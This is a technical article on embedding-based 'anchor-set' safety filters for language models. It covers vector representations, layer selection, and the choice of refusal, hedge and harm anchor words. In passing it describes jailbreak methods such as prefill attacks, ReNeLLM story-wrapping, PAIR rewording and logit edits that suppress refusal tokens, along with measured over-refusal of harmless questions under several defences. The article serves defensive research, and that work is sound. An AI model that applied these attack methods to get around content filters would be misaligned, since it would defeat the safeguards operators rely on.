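# Anchor-set safety filters for language models: choosing safe tokens and defining excluded regions of embedding space

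## What an anchor-set filter is and where it measures distance

An anchor-set safety filter checks the text that enters or leaves a language model by measuring how close it is to two groups of reference points. The safe anchors mark acceptable text, such as neutral words, hedges like "it depends" and polite refusal phrases. What the operator wants to keep out, typically slurs, violence, personal data and instructions for breaking the law, is marked by the excluded anchors. Language models already turn text into points in a space of many dimensions, so the filter can calculate these distances exactly and can catch wording that nobody thought to list.

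"Anchor-set filter" is a descriptive term, not the name of a known method. Researchers have built and tested its parts mostly in separate systems and under other names, and the evidence on how well it works comes from those systems.

### Tokens, vectors and angles

A language model processes and generates text as tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes pieces of words. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. To generate text, the model uses all the tokens so far to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary as a possible next one. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities, and a sampling rule picks one token. The model adds that token to the text and repeats the process.

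Less likely candidates also matter to a safety filter. *SafeDecoding* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) examined the token probabilities of Vicuna-7B, an open model, during an attack pushing it to comply with a harmful request. "Sure" was by far the most likely token, but "I", "Sorry" and "As", which can each begin a refusal, were still among the top candidates. A filter that intervenes at that point therefore has a harmless token to pick instead.

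A language model represents each token as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The model first looks up the token's starting vector, called its embedding, in a table. Each layer then updates the vector and mixes in information from other tokens in the text. The result at a given layer is called the hidden state. To score each possible next token, the model compares the last hidden state with that token's unembedding vector, which is stored in a second table. Some models use the same table for embeddings and unembedding vectors.

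The usual way to compare two vectors a and b is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The cosine of two vectors is their dot product (multiply matching entries and add the results) divided by the product of their lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) it is 24/25, or 0.96, so they point in nearly the same direction. For (3, 4) and (−4, 3) it is 0, so they are perpendicular. Rotating, mirroring or rescaling the whole space leaves the cosine unchanged. *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (2022) relies on this property to describe every data point by its similarities to a set of anchors. A cosine of 0.8 may be unusual in one model and ordinary in another, so the builder has to use harmless text to find out which it is.

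### Five choices

Whoever builds such a filter has to settle five things:

1. the representation, meaning the place where text becomes a vector;
2. the safe set;
3. the excluded set;
4. the rule that turns the two sets into an excluded region;
5. the action the filter takes when text falls in that region, such as blocking it or steering the model to another word.

The simplest rule averages each set into one point, its centroid, and compares a text's distances to the two centroids. Suppose, in a two-dimensional space, that the safe centroid is (1, 0), the excluded centroid is (0.6, 0.8) and a new piece of text is embedded at (0.8, 0.6). Its cosine similarity is 0.80 with the safe centroid and 0.96 with the excluded centroid, a difference of 0.16. If the excluded region covers everything for which this difference is more than 0.1, the text is inside it. A filter with no excluded set might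 well have let the text through, because it is also fairly close to the safe centroid.

Omitting the excluded set avoids collecting unsafe examples, which is unpleasant and never complete, but similarity to safe examples alone separated safe from unsafe responses poorly in one study. *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested this approach on model responses from three public safety datasets. It used AUC, the chance that a score ranks a random safe response and a random unsafe one in the right order, where guessing gives 0.5. On the two datasets with human labels, similarity to the safe centroid gave an AUC of 0.457 to 0.545, while scoring the same vectors along the line from the unsafe average to the safe average gave 0.588 to 0.738. On the third dataset, labeled by a jury of language models, the safe-only score gave 0.358 to 0.405, which means it ranked the unsafe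 response as safer more often than not. The two-sided score gave 0.754 to 0.793. Response length alone had a higher AUC than the safe centroid on two of the three datasets.

This happens because safe and unsafe answers to the same question share a topic, so the two averages point in nearly the same direction. The group whose average reaches further along that direction gets the higher score, and that can easily be the unsafe group. Kadadekar proves that no number of safe examples can determine which group will score higher, because for any set of them, one possible population of unsafe text scores lower than the safe text and another scores higher. The result applies to cosine similarity to a single average, not to other one-sided methods, some of which also model how the safe examples spread. The two-sided score isn't very reliable either, at 0.588, but it at least tends to rank the two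 groups in the right order, which is why an anchor-set filter has two sets.

### Four places to measure

The same anchors can give good or useless distances depending on where the builder takes the vectors. There are four main candidates.

| Where | Context the vector reflects | Cost | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input token embeddings | None: one vector per token, whatever surrounds it | A table lookup | Anyone with the model's weights |
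| Unembedding vectors | None of their own; a hidden state compared with them brings the context | A few dot products per token, plus some preparation | Anyone with the weights |
| Hidden states at a chosen layer | In a text generator, everything up to that position | Little extra if the model is running anyway, plus a search for the layer | The provider, or anyone with the weights |
| External sentence encoder | The whole passage, up to a length limit | A second model, usually small, run at each check | Anyone who can read the text |

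If "kill" is a single token, it has the same input embedding when a system administrator asks how to kill a frozen process as when someone else asks how to kill a neighbour. Its cosine with every anchor is therefore the same too, so any rule based on those cosines treats the token identically in both questions. Even with better anchors or a better threshold, the rule can't block "kill" in the second question without also blocking it in the first.

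Averaging the embeddings of all the tokens in the question reduces the problem, because "frozen" and "process" pull the average towards computing. But the average still ignores word order and reflects only which tokens appear and how often. That is often enough to tell what a text is about, but much less useful for telling what the writer wants, because a question, a warning and a refusal on the same subject will have similar averages.

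Unembedding vectors have the same defect when a filter compares words only with one another. They are more useful for measuring hidden states, because the model chooses its next word by comparing hidden states with them. *J-Anchor* (Yang, Zhao and Li, 2026) starts from two word lists, one for refusal ("sorry", "cannot", "unable") and one for harm ("illegal", "harmful", "malicious"). It takes the unembedding vectors of those words and subtracts the average over the whole vocabulary. Because these vectors apply to the model's final hidden state, the method maps them back to a middle layer with a Jacobian lens, which is an estimate, made once per model, of how a small change in that layer's hidden state alters the final one. It then reduces the harm vectors to a single axis and the refusal vectors to the fewest axes that capture 90% of their variation (in squared singular values). To make up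 for the missing absolute scale, it runs 500 harmless prompts with reference responses and expresses each later reading as a number of standard deviations from the harmless average.

The defence targets prefill attacks, in which the attacker writes the opening words of the model's answer. As the forced opening grew longer, the refusal reading fell to the level of harmless text, while the harm reading weakened but stayed above that of harmless text. By that point, a filter that checked only for a missing refusal would have had little basis for distinguishing an attack from an ordinary conversation, but one that also measured the harm axis would still have had a signal. Word lists can therefore give directions that work in context, though only for someone with access to the model's weights.

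Hidden states can separate the two uses of "kill", but it matters where in the sentence the filter reads them. Most current text generators are decoders, which process text from left to right, so the hidden state at "kill" doesn't reflect the later words that settle its meaning. A filter on a decoder therefore has to read a later position, usually the last one, as *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) does. Reading position by position suits text diffusion models, which revise a whole draft over several passes. For those, *The Tokens Strike Back* (2026) applies almost the same toy rule as above, intervening at a position only if the hidden state there is closer to the average harmful state than to the average safe one.

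Using hidden states also ties the filter to one model. If the provider retrains the model, the anchors need recomputing. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* is based on the claim that removing a model's safety training collapses the separation a filter would rely on.

An external sentence encoder is a separate model that reads a passage and returns one vector for all of it. It needs no access to the model being filtered, so it is the only one of the four that a company can use if it rents a model through an interface that returns only text. The anchors can be plain phrases. *DIESEL* (2024), for example, compares candidate continuations with descriptions such as "violence and violent crimes". Running the encoder adds computation at every check, and the checks repeat as the text grows if the filter works during generation. The encoder also ignores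 any text past its length limit, which was 256 tokens for one of the two sentence encoders in Kadadekar's tests and 384 for the other.

Kadadekar's figures also allow a rough comparison of two sentence encoders with two sets of averaged final-layer hidden states from Qwen2.5 models. On any one dataset, the best and worst of these four representations differed by at most 0.07 in the two-sided score. Adding the unsafe reference made a larger difference on the same datasets. The comparison is a little unfair to hidden states because the final layer may not be the best one.

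### Finding the layer

Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, presented at the computational linguistics conference EACL, give a procedure for choosing the layer. They take 250 safe and 250 unsafe prompts, run them through an unmodified model and record the hidden states at every layer. At each layer they compute the direction that best separates the two groups by linear discriminant analysis. This is the difference between the two centroids, corrected for the way the examples spread around them:

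w = S⁻¹ (mean of unsafe − mean of safe)

where S measures the spread within the groups. They project another 100 labelled prompts onto w, compute the AUC, and keep the layer with the highest value. A simple linear classifier trained at that layer then does the filtering. Nothing in the layer search depends on the classifier, so someone with two anchor sets and a hundred or so labelled test prompts could run the same sweep.

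To check the choice of layer, the team also trained a classifier at every layer of eight models and compared the results on five test sets. In the four decoders, which have between 1.1 and about 3 billion parameters, classifiers at the input layer did poorly, with an AUC between 0.52 and 0.65. AUC peaked in deeper layers at between 0.80 and 0.99, depending on the model and the test. In Llama 3.2 3B on social-media policy prompts, AUC was 0.52 at the input, 0.73 one layer up, 0.86 at layer 4 and 0.92 at layers 13 and 14 of 28, then fell slightly. The sweep always chose a layer with an AUC within 0.015 of the best available. Since the peaks are broad, being off by a layer or two lowers AUC only slightly.

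By contrast, three of the four encoders (models that read text in both directions and produce vectors instead of new text) were already close to their peak at the input layer. On social media, for example, they scored 0.90 or 0.91 there, against peaks of 0.91 or 0.92. This is probably because the encoder vectors pooled all the tokens of a prompt at that layer and the decoder vectors did not. If so, the encoders were classifying by vocabulary, which was nearly enough for these prompts, and the result does not refute the "kill" argument. Results on ToxiGen, a collection of machine-generated hate speech with few explicit slurs, support this explanation. The same three encoders scored 0.73 or 0.74 at the input layer and gained six to eight points with depth. A test set on which a word count scores 0.90 cannot show whether a filter uses context, so a builder should run that simple baseline before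 trying anything deeper.

Sentence encoders can also show less separation at their last layer than at earlier ones. On the social-media prompts, BGE-base, an encoder made for sentence similarity, fell from 0.91 in its middle layers to 0.83 at its last, and two larger encoders declined at the end too. Sentence encoders normally return the output of the last layer. If the pattern holds for the vectors they return in ordinary use, the most convenient representation loses some of the separation that exists a few layers earlier.

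The classifiers' performance depended heavily on the kind of harm. Ermellino and colleagues report F1, which balances missed harm against false alarms and has a maximum of 1. With Llama 3.2 3B, it was 0.99 for finance prompts, about 0.87 for prompt injection (text that tries to override a system's instructions), around 0.8 for social media and 0.74 for ToxiGen. This ordering fits *Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026), a study of language and image models in which separation inside the language models weakened as the subject areas became more ambiguous. Of the dedicated guard models in the comparison, Llama Guard 3 1B did best on ToxiGen with 0.67, and Granite Guardian scored 0.88 on finance. The comparison favors the classifiers because they had learned from 500 examples of the same dataset, while the guard models ran as published. The time saving is better supported. On ToxiGen's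 roughly 250,000 texts, the whole procedure, including the layer search, took 16 minutes with Llama 3.2 3B, while the guard models took between 34 minutes and seven hours.

The paper's title somewhat overstates its results. Its "single direction" is computed separately for each domain and language, so it is not a universal axis of safety. The causal test is also weak. The team subtracted the classifier's own direction from the hidden states of unsafe prompts, and the same classifier then labelled nearly all of them safe. Moving a point against a classifier's weights flips its output almost by construction, so the test does not establish that the language model uses the direction when it generates text. This hardly matters for a filter, which needs only a direction that tracks harm, but it would matter for changing the model's behaviour by shifting its hidden states along that direction.

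Model size may also matter. *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment* (2025) used emotion as a stand-in of similar complexity to safety. It found no separation at layer 3. At the final layer, it found clear clusters in models whose hidden states had more than 3,000 dimensions, but overlapping clusters in smaller models. The small decoders in the EACL study did much better than this result would suggest, perhaps because a direction fitted to labelled examples can find a gap that isn't visible in the overall shape of the clusters.

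### Where the idea comes from

The earliest precursor of the anchor-set filter is the word blocklist. Xu and colleagues mention that the chatbots Bing Chat and Bard used keyword matching together with some analysis of meaning. A blocklist takes little computation and is easy to audit, but it catches only the listed spellings. *Don't Say It!* (2026), in which language models play the party game Taboo, compares three methods that move from listed words towards concepts: telling the model which words to avoid, blocking those tokens during generation, and suppressing the corresponding concepts in the model's internal representations. Even the instructions had to rule out every word with the same root as a forbidden one. An excluded region extends the ban from shared roots to shared meaning, and likewise risks blocking harmless words that are close to forbidden ones.

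The other method that anchor-set filters build on is nearest-prototype classification, which averages the known examples of each class and assigns a new item to the class with the closest average. Prototypical Networks made this a standard method for learning from few examples, and *HoloAegis* (2026) uses a related method to build safe and unsafe anchors for a text filter, with many centroids per class. An early filter for the image generator Stable Diffusion compared each picture with 17 fixed concept vectors. *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (2022) found that all 17 concerned sexual content and none concerned violence.

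The word "anchor", meaning a reference point for measuring similarity, is also used in work on relative representations, which offers advice on choosing anchor sets. *Relative Representations of Latent Spaces enable Efficient Semantic Channel Equalization* (2024) uses the centroids of clusters in the data as anchors, so that each represents a distinct feature. *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products* (2026) warns that redundant anchors or poor coverage directly limit the result. Neither paper is about safety, but a safety filter whose anchors were twenty near-synonyms of "sorry" would have the same problems of redundancy and poor coverage.

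The word "anchor" has quite different meanings elsewhere in the safety literature. In *Anchored Decoding*, by He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), the anchor is a second language model trained only on openly licensed text. At each step, the method blends this trusted model's next-token probabilities with those of a stronger, riskier model, and keeps the total divergence between the blend and the trusted model within a budget the user sets. The aim is to stop verbatim copying of copyrighted books, and there are no reference words, excluded set or region. Yang and colleagues use "anchor" for the model's own state just before the attacker's words begin. In *Safety Anchor* (2026), "safety anchors" are high-risk queries, used eight at a time from a pool of 24, that help protect a model during fine-tuning. In *ARREST* (2026), a "safe anchor" is the representation of a refusal, and training pulls the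 model's output towards it.

The closest match in wording is in an image-generation paper, *SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026), which has hand-written "safe anchor phrases", five in its compact set, and three "unsafe anchor phrases", all sexual. For text, no known paper contrasts neutral, hedging and refusal words with slurs, violence, personal data and illegal instructions. *Safety Instincts* (2025) sorts tokens into those that acknowledge a risk, general ones, and those that signal compliance. *Beyond Token Positions* (2026) contrasts refusal tokens with compliance tokens such as "Sure" and "Certainly". Its refusal list for LLaDA-8B-Instruct, drawn from an analysis of that model, includes "Illegal" and "Dangerous", which Yang and colleagues place in their harm list.

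## Choosing the safe anchors: neutral, hedging and refusal words

The word "illegal" can end up on either side of an anchor-set filter because it occurs both in dangerous requests and in the refusals that answer them. Safe anchors are hard to choose largely because words that seem typical of acceptable text often appear in unacceptable text too. A list that looks sensible can also give odd distances once a model converts its words into vectors.

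### What each kind of anchor protects

Neutral words help keep the filter from blocking ordinary text. Without them, the safe set contains only hedging and refusal words, which a plain answer about bus times does not resemble. Suppose that, in a two-dimensional space, neutral words lie at (1, 0), refusal words at (0, 1) and the bus answer at (1, 0), and that the answer's cosine with the excluded centroid is 0.3. If neutral and refusal words each make up half of the safe set, its centroid is (0.5, 0.5) and the answer's cosine with it is 0.71. The excluded cosine minus the safe cosine is then −0.41, far below the cut-off of 0.1 in the earlier example. With nine refusal words for every neutral one, the safe centroid moves to (0.1, 0.9), the answer's cosine with it falls to 0.11 and the difference rises to 0.19. The filter now blocks the answer, even though the excluded set is unchanged.

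Too many neutral words cause the opposite problem. Harmful instructions also consist mostly of ordinary words, so a safe centroid built from ordinary words is close to nearly everything and can't help tell texts apart. Yang and colleagues avoid this by using neutral text as the zero point of the scale instead of as an anchor. They use one harmless baseline for the position just before the answer and another for positions within the answer, so a reading of zero means ordinary for that position.

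Hedges in the safe set, such as "it depends" or "ask a pharmacist first", help keep the filter from excluding careful answers on delicate subjects. An answer about safe doses of a painkiller shares much of its vocabulary with a question about overdosing, so without hedges among the safe anchors, the filter may exclude it. With too many, anyone can move a harmful text towards the safe centroid, and so past the filter, by adding a few cautious phrases. Hedges also make poor single-token anchors. "Depends" appears in "the boiling point depends on pressure" as well as in cautious answers, so a builder who wants hedging anchors will probably need whole phrases, embedded with a sentence encoder or as hidden states.

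Without refusal words among the safe anchors, a filter may block the model's refusals, because a refusal usually names the action being refused, which puts it near the excluded anchors. Too many refusal words make the filter block plain answers, as in the bus example, and also push the model to refuse harmless requests if the filter steers generation towards the safe set.

Closeness to refusal words is a good sign in a finished answer but a warning sign in the model's hidden states before the answer begins. J-Anchor, the defence that Yang and colleagues built, reads those earlier states. It switches on when the stronger of the refusal and harm readings, averaged over three layers, is more than 0.75 standard deviations above the harmless average. A filter that checks both the earlier states and the finished answer therefore needs a different safe set for each.

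### Growing a set from hand-written seeds

J-Anchor's word lists start from seeds, words that a person picked. The English refusal seeds are "sorry", "cannot", "can't", "unable", "refuse", "decline" and "won't", plus the stem "apolog". The harm list is longer and ranges from "malicious" and "criminal" to milder words such as "wrong" and "inappropriate", with stems such as "prohibit" and "illicit". The expansion then runs separately for each model, because vocabularies differ:

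1. Write each seed in four forms: as it stands, with a space in front, with a capital letter, and with both.
2. Keep a form only if the model's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, encodes it as exactly one token.
3. For the refusal set, also try "apologize", "apologise" and "apologies", and add the last token of "can't" in each of its two apostrophe styles.
4. Search the vocabulary for tokens that begin with one of the stems, and add them.
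5. Remove duplicates.

The space in step 1 matters because tokenizers commonly store a word with a leading space as a separate token, with its own vector. A builder who tried only the form without the space could miss the version used mid-sentence.

*Beyond Token Positions* lists the ten tokens most typical of refusals by Dream-v0-Instruct-7B, a text diffusion model. The list shows how the model's tokenizer splits several of these seeds. "Sorry", "unable" and "Cannot" appear as single tokens, so at least one form of each would pass step 2. "Can't" is missing because the tokenizer splits it into "can" and "'t", and "'t" appears instead. All four forms of the word are split this way, so step 2 rejects them all. The set would then lose one of the most common ways of saying no, but step 3 puts "'t" back.

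Keeping the last piece of "can't" is better than keeping the first, since "can" would anchor the opposite meaning. But "'t" also ends "don't", "isn't" and "doesn't", so "the bus doesn't stop here" contains a refusal anchor. "Won't" presumably splits the same way, and its first piece, "won", is unrelated to refusing.

Searching by stem catches words that a tokenizer splits. If "apologise" splits into "apolog" and "ise", none of its four forms is a single token, but the search still finds the first piece. Short stems are risky because they can match unrelated words, as "harm" matches "harmony" and "harmonica". The search must also ignore the leading space, or it will miss most of the forms that matter.

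In a filter that averages its anchors, the tokenizer also affects how much each word counts, because a seed with four surviving forms has four times the weight of a seed with one. Averaging the forms of each word first, and then the words, would fix this. J-Anchor is less affected because it reduces each set to a few axes, though repeated forms still strengthen the axis they share.

The choice of seeds can also leave the two sets covering different languages. Both of J-Anchor's lists include Chinese entries, but only the harm list includes Russian ones. A refusal written in Russian might therefore register on the harm side with less on the refusal side to balance it. Yang and colleagues didn't test this. The effect may be small, since a model's internal directions often carry over between languages. Such a mismatch is easy to check for in any new pair of lists.

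### Ranking the words that safety training changed

A second way to find refusal words is to measure which ones a model learned to use when its developers trained it to be safe. *Beyond Token Positions* does this for two diffusion models, LLaDA-8B-Instruct and Dream. Each has a base version that hasn't had this training. A diffusion model of this type starts with a row of blanks and fills in a few at each step, so both versions can look at the same half-finished draft and give their probabilities for every blank. The score of a token v is

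s(v) = average of [p_trained(v) − p_base(v)]

over a set of harmful prompts, the first eight steps and the first eight positions of the answer. If the trained version gives "sorry" a probability of 0.30 and the base version gives it 0.01, that draft contributes 0.29. A word that both versions find equally likely contributes nothing, however common it is.

The highest-scoring tokens then go through a second test. The team measured how much probability the trained model gives each candidate on harmless prompts, taken from the programming benchmark HumanEval. They dropped any candidate whose 95th percentile there was too high, or too close to its 95th percentile on harmful prompts. These are the ten tokens at the top of each final list, sorted here by the job they seem to do:

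| Apparent job | LLaDA-8B-Instruct | Dream-v0-Instruct-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Apologizing or saying no | sorry, cannot, unable, 't | sorry, 't, Cannot, unable, Refuse |
| Filling out the sentence | but, assist, information, provide | really, Important, information, Assist |
| Naming a harm | Illegal, Dangerous | harmful |

Four in every ten of these words have no obvious connection with refusing. Most of those probably come from stock sentences. Over 97% of LLaDA's safe answers to StrongREJECT, a collection of harmful requests, follow the pattern "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that", which accounts for "but" and "assist". "Really" probably comes from "I'm really sorry", and "Important" from the hedge "it's important to note".

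The harmless prompts did little to remove these words, probably because the prompts were all about code. An answer to a programming task rarely opens with "but", "really" or "information", so those words looked specific to refusals. A sample of everyday questions would have been a stricter test, since helpful answers often begin with "I'd be happy to assist".

How much the noise matters depends on how the word list is used. The study's defence, Refusal-Aware Early Commitment (RAEC), checks only the first eight positions and the first eight steps. It fixes a refusal token in place if refusal words keep a clear lead over compliance words there for three steps in a row. In that window, "but" probably follows "sorry". An anchor-set filter that compares "but" and "information" with text of every kind lacks this protection. A builder who borrows a ranked list should trim it by hand first.

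The team did check the compliance words by hand. They collected answers that a guard model had judged unsafe, counted the tokens in them, and read through the most frequent ones. They discarded formatting marks, dataset quirks and words tied to a particular subject. The ten that remained are "Sure", "Here", "Here's", "Certainly", "Yes", "Okay", "Step", "First", "Instructions" and "Guide". The list is cleaner, but every word on it could also appear in a harmless answer, such as a recipe. It distinguishes complying from refusing, which is all RAEC needs, but not harmful compliance from harmless compliance. Used as excluded anchors, these words would bias a filter against any step-by-step answer.

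### The first word of a refusal

Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*, take the words from a model's own refusals. They give the model 36 harmful requests covering 18 kinds of harm and collect two responses to each. GPT-4 checks that each response is a refusal, and the model generates another if it isn't. They then count how often each token comes first in the 72 refusals. When the model answers a user, their method, D-STT, samples the first token according to those frequencies, and the model writes the rest as usual.

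The models tested began most of their refusals with "I". Llama 2 7B began 87.5% of its refusals with "I", 8.3% with "As" and 4.2% with "It". Qwen2.5, Gemma 2, DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.1 and three other models either showed similar figures or began every refusal with "I". Collecting 180 refusals from Llama 2 instead of 72 changed the share of "I" by only two percentage points.

"I" is close to useless as an anchor because it begins as many friendly sentences as unfriendly ones. When D-STT forced Llama 2 to start with "I" in reply to a question about wrapping a present, the answer began with "I'm glad you asked!" and went on to give the instructions. Forcing "I" works on harmful requests because the model can no longer open with "Sure" and is likely to continue with "cannot". The word's position in embedding space plays no part. A list of words that steer a model well can therefore be a bad list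 of reference points, so it matters which purpose a published list was made for.

### Why a word for harm can mark a refusal

Refusals tend to give reasons, such as "that is illegal". People who write instructions for a crime seldom call it illegal, so when the word appears in the first few words of a reply to a harmful request, it is much more likely to be part of a refusal than part of instructions. The ranking in *Beyond Token Positions* is based only on these opening words, which is why it includes "Illegal" and "Dangerous" as signs of refusal.

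Attackers rely on the same association. *Strategic Deflection* (Rachidy, Hmamouche et al., 2025) describes attacks on models whose token scores the attacker can edit. One attack lowers the scores of "unethical" and "illegal" as well as "I cannot" and "I'm sorry". Another forces the model to write "legal" wherever "illegal" was likely. Both attacks would make little sense if words for harm appeared mainly in harmful answers.

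J-Anchor's harm list conflicts with this less than its name suggests, because the defence uses the harm reading as evidence that the model has recognized a dangerous request. The higher the reading, the higher the level to which the defence restores the refusal signal. It never pushes the model away from "illegal" or "dangerous". Both studies thus treat "illegal" as a sign that the model has noticed a problem.

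The main danger is copying such a list into the excluded set of a filter that checks finished answers, because the filter would then count "I can't help, because that's illegal" as partly harmful. When the anchors are single words without context, words that name harm are best kept out of both sets. A builder who needs these words should include them in phrases, such as "that would be illegal" in the safe set.

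### How well the lists work

Prefill attacks that forced a short opening succeeded on 54% to 89% of harmful requests across four undefended models and three test sets. J-Anchor lowered every rate to 5% or less. With 500-token openings, it cut success rates from 82–94% to at most 11.5%, and to at most 2.5% on three of the four models.

Yang and colleagues didn't vary the word lists, so we don't know how many of the seeds were necessary. They did vary how the words were processed, and in one version they left out the Jacobian lens and used the word vectors directly in the middle layers. With Llama 3.1 8B and the long forced opening, attacks then succeeded 79.9% of the time, compared with 0.3% for the full method. Random directions gave 80.5%, so without the lens the chosen words were barely better than random. On Gemma 4, even random directions cut success to 0.3%, so its results are weak evidence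 about the choice of words.

A direction computed from example prompts, with no word list, came close to J-Anchor on most models. It allowed 4.5% of the long attacks on Llama. The team tuned the method's settings on the same benchmarks used for the final scores, which makes its results look somewhat better than they should. Still, a builder who has a few hundred labelled prompts may not need seed words.

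Gu and colleagues tested D-STT against eight attacks, with 50 prompts each. The average attack success rate fell from 78.5% to 8% on Vicuna 7B, from 51% to 15% on Qwen2.5 7B, and from 11% to 1% on Llama 2. D-STT was weakest against ReNeLLM, an attack that rewrites a request and hides it inside a story or a coding task. ReNeLLM still worked 46% of the time on Vicuna and 38% on Qwen2.5.

RAEC had smaller effects. On HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests, unsafe answers fell from 28.75% to 23.25% for LLaDA and from 10% to 5.25% for Dream. The study also tested different token lists on LLaDA against an attack designed for diffusion models. The attack succeeded 8% of the time with no defence, 6% with the refusal tokens, 9% with random tokens and 12% with the compliance tokens. The order is as expected, but the benchmark has only 100 prompts, so the difference between the refusal list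 and no defence is just two answers.

The drawback to watch for is over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests. The table shows the share of questions each model refused on XSTest, a set of 250 safe questions, many of which sound dangerous.

| Method | Model | Without the defence | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| J-Anchor | Llama 3.1 8B | 7.6% | 7.6% |
| J-Anchor | Gemma 4 E4B | 12.0% | 16.0% |
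| J-Anchor | Qwen3.5 4B | 6.0% | 6.4% |
| J-Anchor | Qwen3 8B | 4.0% | 5.6% |
| D-STT | Llama 2 7B | 41.2% | 42.4% |
| D-STT | Vicuna 7B | 34.0% | 36.0% |
| D-STT | Qwen2.5 7B | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| D-STT | Gemma 2 9B | 12.0% | 20.8% |

Gu and colleagues call their refusal rates nearly comparable to those of the undefended models. That is fair for three of the models, but Gemma 2 refused 22 more of the 250 questions. Forcing "I" also lowered Qwen2.5's pass rate on code completion from 72% to 63%. Forcing more refusal wording does far more damage. On Llama 2, forcing the first token lowered the score for general answer quality by about 1.5%, forcing the first two lowered it by 11%, and forcing four lowered it by 23.5%, while safety improved by only about 3%.

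The measured increase in refusals of harmless requests under J-Anchor depends on which model judges the responses. On OKTest, a second set of harmless requests, one judge model classified 22.7% of Gemma 4's responses as refusals without the defence and 26.7% with it, an increase of 4.0 percentage points. A different judge model classified 3.0% and 11.7% as refusals, an increase of 8.7 points.

*Beyond Token Positions* does not test for over-refusal. It reports that accuracy barely changed on school mathematics and on sorting news stories, but few models would refuse those tasks anyway. It is therefore still unclear whether including "information" and "but" in the refusal list causes needless refusals.

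### Safe wording, harmful content

An anchor-set filter gives credit for cautious or ordinary wording on the assumption that such wording goes with safe content. This assumption is strongest for refusal words, but it can fail even there. In one experiment in *Beyond Token Positions*, the researchers inserted a compliant sentence three quarters of the way through the blank answer before LLaDA began to fill it in, and unsafe answers rose from 1.3% to 29.7%. Some of the printed examples open with the standard apology and then provide what they have just refused. An average over such an answer would include the refusal words and could look acceptable.

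A refusal word can be a model's top candidate during generation and still not appear in the final answer. In 98% of LLaDA's unsafe answers, a refusal token was at some point the model's top choice for one of the first 16 positions, but the model wrote one there in only about 4% of them. The refusal signal lasted 21 steps on average in safe answers and seven in unsafe ones. A filter that checks candidate words during generation should therefore measure how long the signal persists, because a single appearance is weak evidence that the answer will be safe.

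Compliant wording isn't a reliable sign of harm either. Rachidy and colleagues trained models under attack to respond to dangerous requests with something related but harmless. Each pair in their training data contains a safe answer and a harmful one that begin with the same phrase, chosen from 34 expressions of agreement. In one pair, the request is about stealing from a museum. The safe answer describes how museums protect their collections, and the harmful one gives advice on the theft. The two answers also share a topic and much of their vocabulary. A safe set made up of refusal words would give the safe answer no credit.

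Hedges are easier still to attach to harmful content. Rachidy and colleagues used a language model to judge their results because the attacks they studied can produce harmful text with ethical disclaimers, which a keyword check can wrongly count as a refusal. D-STT's main success measure is a keyword check. Its list of refusal phrases includes "It's important to note" and "As an", so a harmful answer containing either could pass as a refusal. To check for this, Gu and colleagues had two people read 50 supposedly harmless answers per model, and the readers found no harmful ones. The keyword check worked for those attacks, but an attacker who knew that the safe set contained hedges could ask the model for a disclaimer.

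Neutral wording is a weaker signal of safety than hedging or refusal. One of D-STT's failures on Vicuna began "I have enhanced the code" and listed the stages of a website attack inside ordinary print statements, with nearly every word suited to a programming tutorial.

A control experiment in the same paper comes closest to testing a neutral anchor. Gu and colleagues forced the first word to be "Hi", which can begin a refusal or an agreement equally well. On Vicuna, this cut the success rate of PAIR, an attack in which a second model keeps rewording the request, from 88% to 46%, while tokens from real refusals cut it to 6%. On Llama 2, "Hi" left the rate at 18%, and the refusal tokens cut it to zero. Some of the benefit on Vicuna evidently came just from preventing the model from starting with "Sure". However, the experiment used "Hi" as a forced first word, not as a point for measuring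 distance.

None of these four studies isolates the effect of neutral or hedging anchors. A direct test would keep the excluded set fixed and compare safe sets made of refusals alone, refusals with neutral words, refusals with hedges, and all three. It would need to include harmful texts with disclaimers added, where hedges should do the most damage, and careful answers to medical and legal questions, where they should help most. Until then, a builder has reason to include refusal phrases, use neutral text for calibration, and give hedges too little weight to move a text out of the excluded region on their own.

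## Choosing the excluded anchors: slurs, violence, personal data and illegal instructions

An excluded anchor is most reliable when its meaning stays the same in every context. Slurs come fairly close to that, but words for violence have many harmless senses, personal data is private only in relation to certain people, and illegal instructions consist largely of words found in ordinary manuals. Single-word anchors will therefore probably produce a usable filter for slurs and a poor one for the other three categories.

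| Category | Anchors that suit it | What the anchors need beside them |
|---|---|---|
| Slurs | The word in a short sentence, in several spellings | A blocklist for exact matches and a check for quotation |
| Violence | Descriptions or examples that name an act and a target | A model that reads the context |
| Personal data | Words that usually surround an identifier; descriptions of sensitive topics | Pattern matching, a trained detector and rules on who may receive what |
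| Illegal instructions | Example requests and answers, grouped by subject | Harmless examples on the same subjects, a trained classifier and local legal advice |

### Slurs

Most of a slur's offence is in the word itself, so an ordinary blocklist can handle the known spellings. Anchors help only with altered spellings and new slurs. The builder should embed the whole word in a short sentence, because a tokenizer may split it into pieces that also appear in harmless words.

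A slur shares many contexts with the neutral name of the group it insults, and words that occur in similar contexts tend to get similar vectors. A wide excluded region around the slur can therefore include ordinary sentences about the group, so the safe set needs such sentences for every group the slur list covers.

People also use the same slur for different purposes. One user insults somebody with it, another quotes it from a court report, and a third repeats it while asking how to report a bully. Members of the targeted group may use it among themselves. An anchor made of the word alone can't separate these uses. Reporting phrases such as "he called me" can go in the safe set, but anyone can put such a phrase in front of abuse. A milder response, such as masking the word and letting the rest through, may be better because it does little damage if the word was a quotation.

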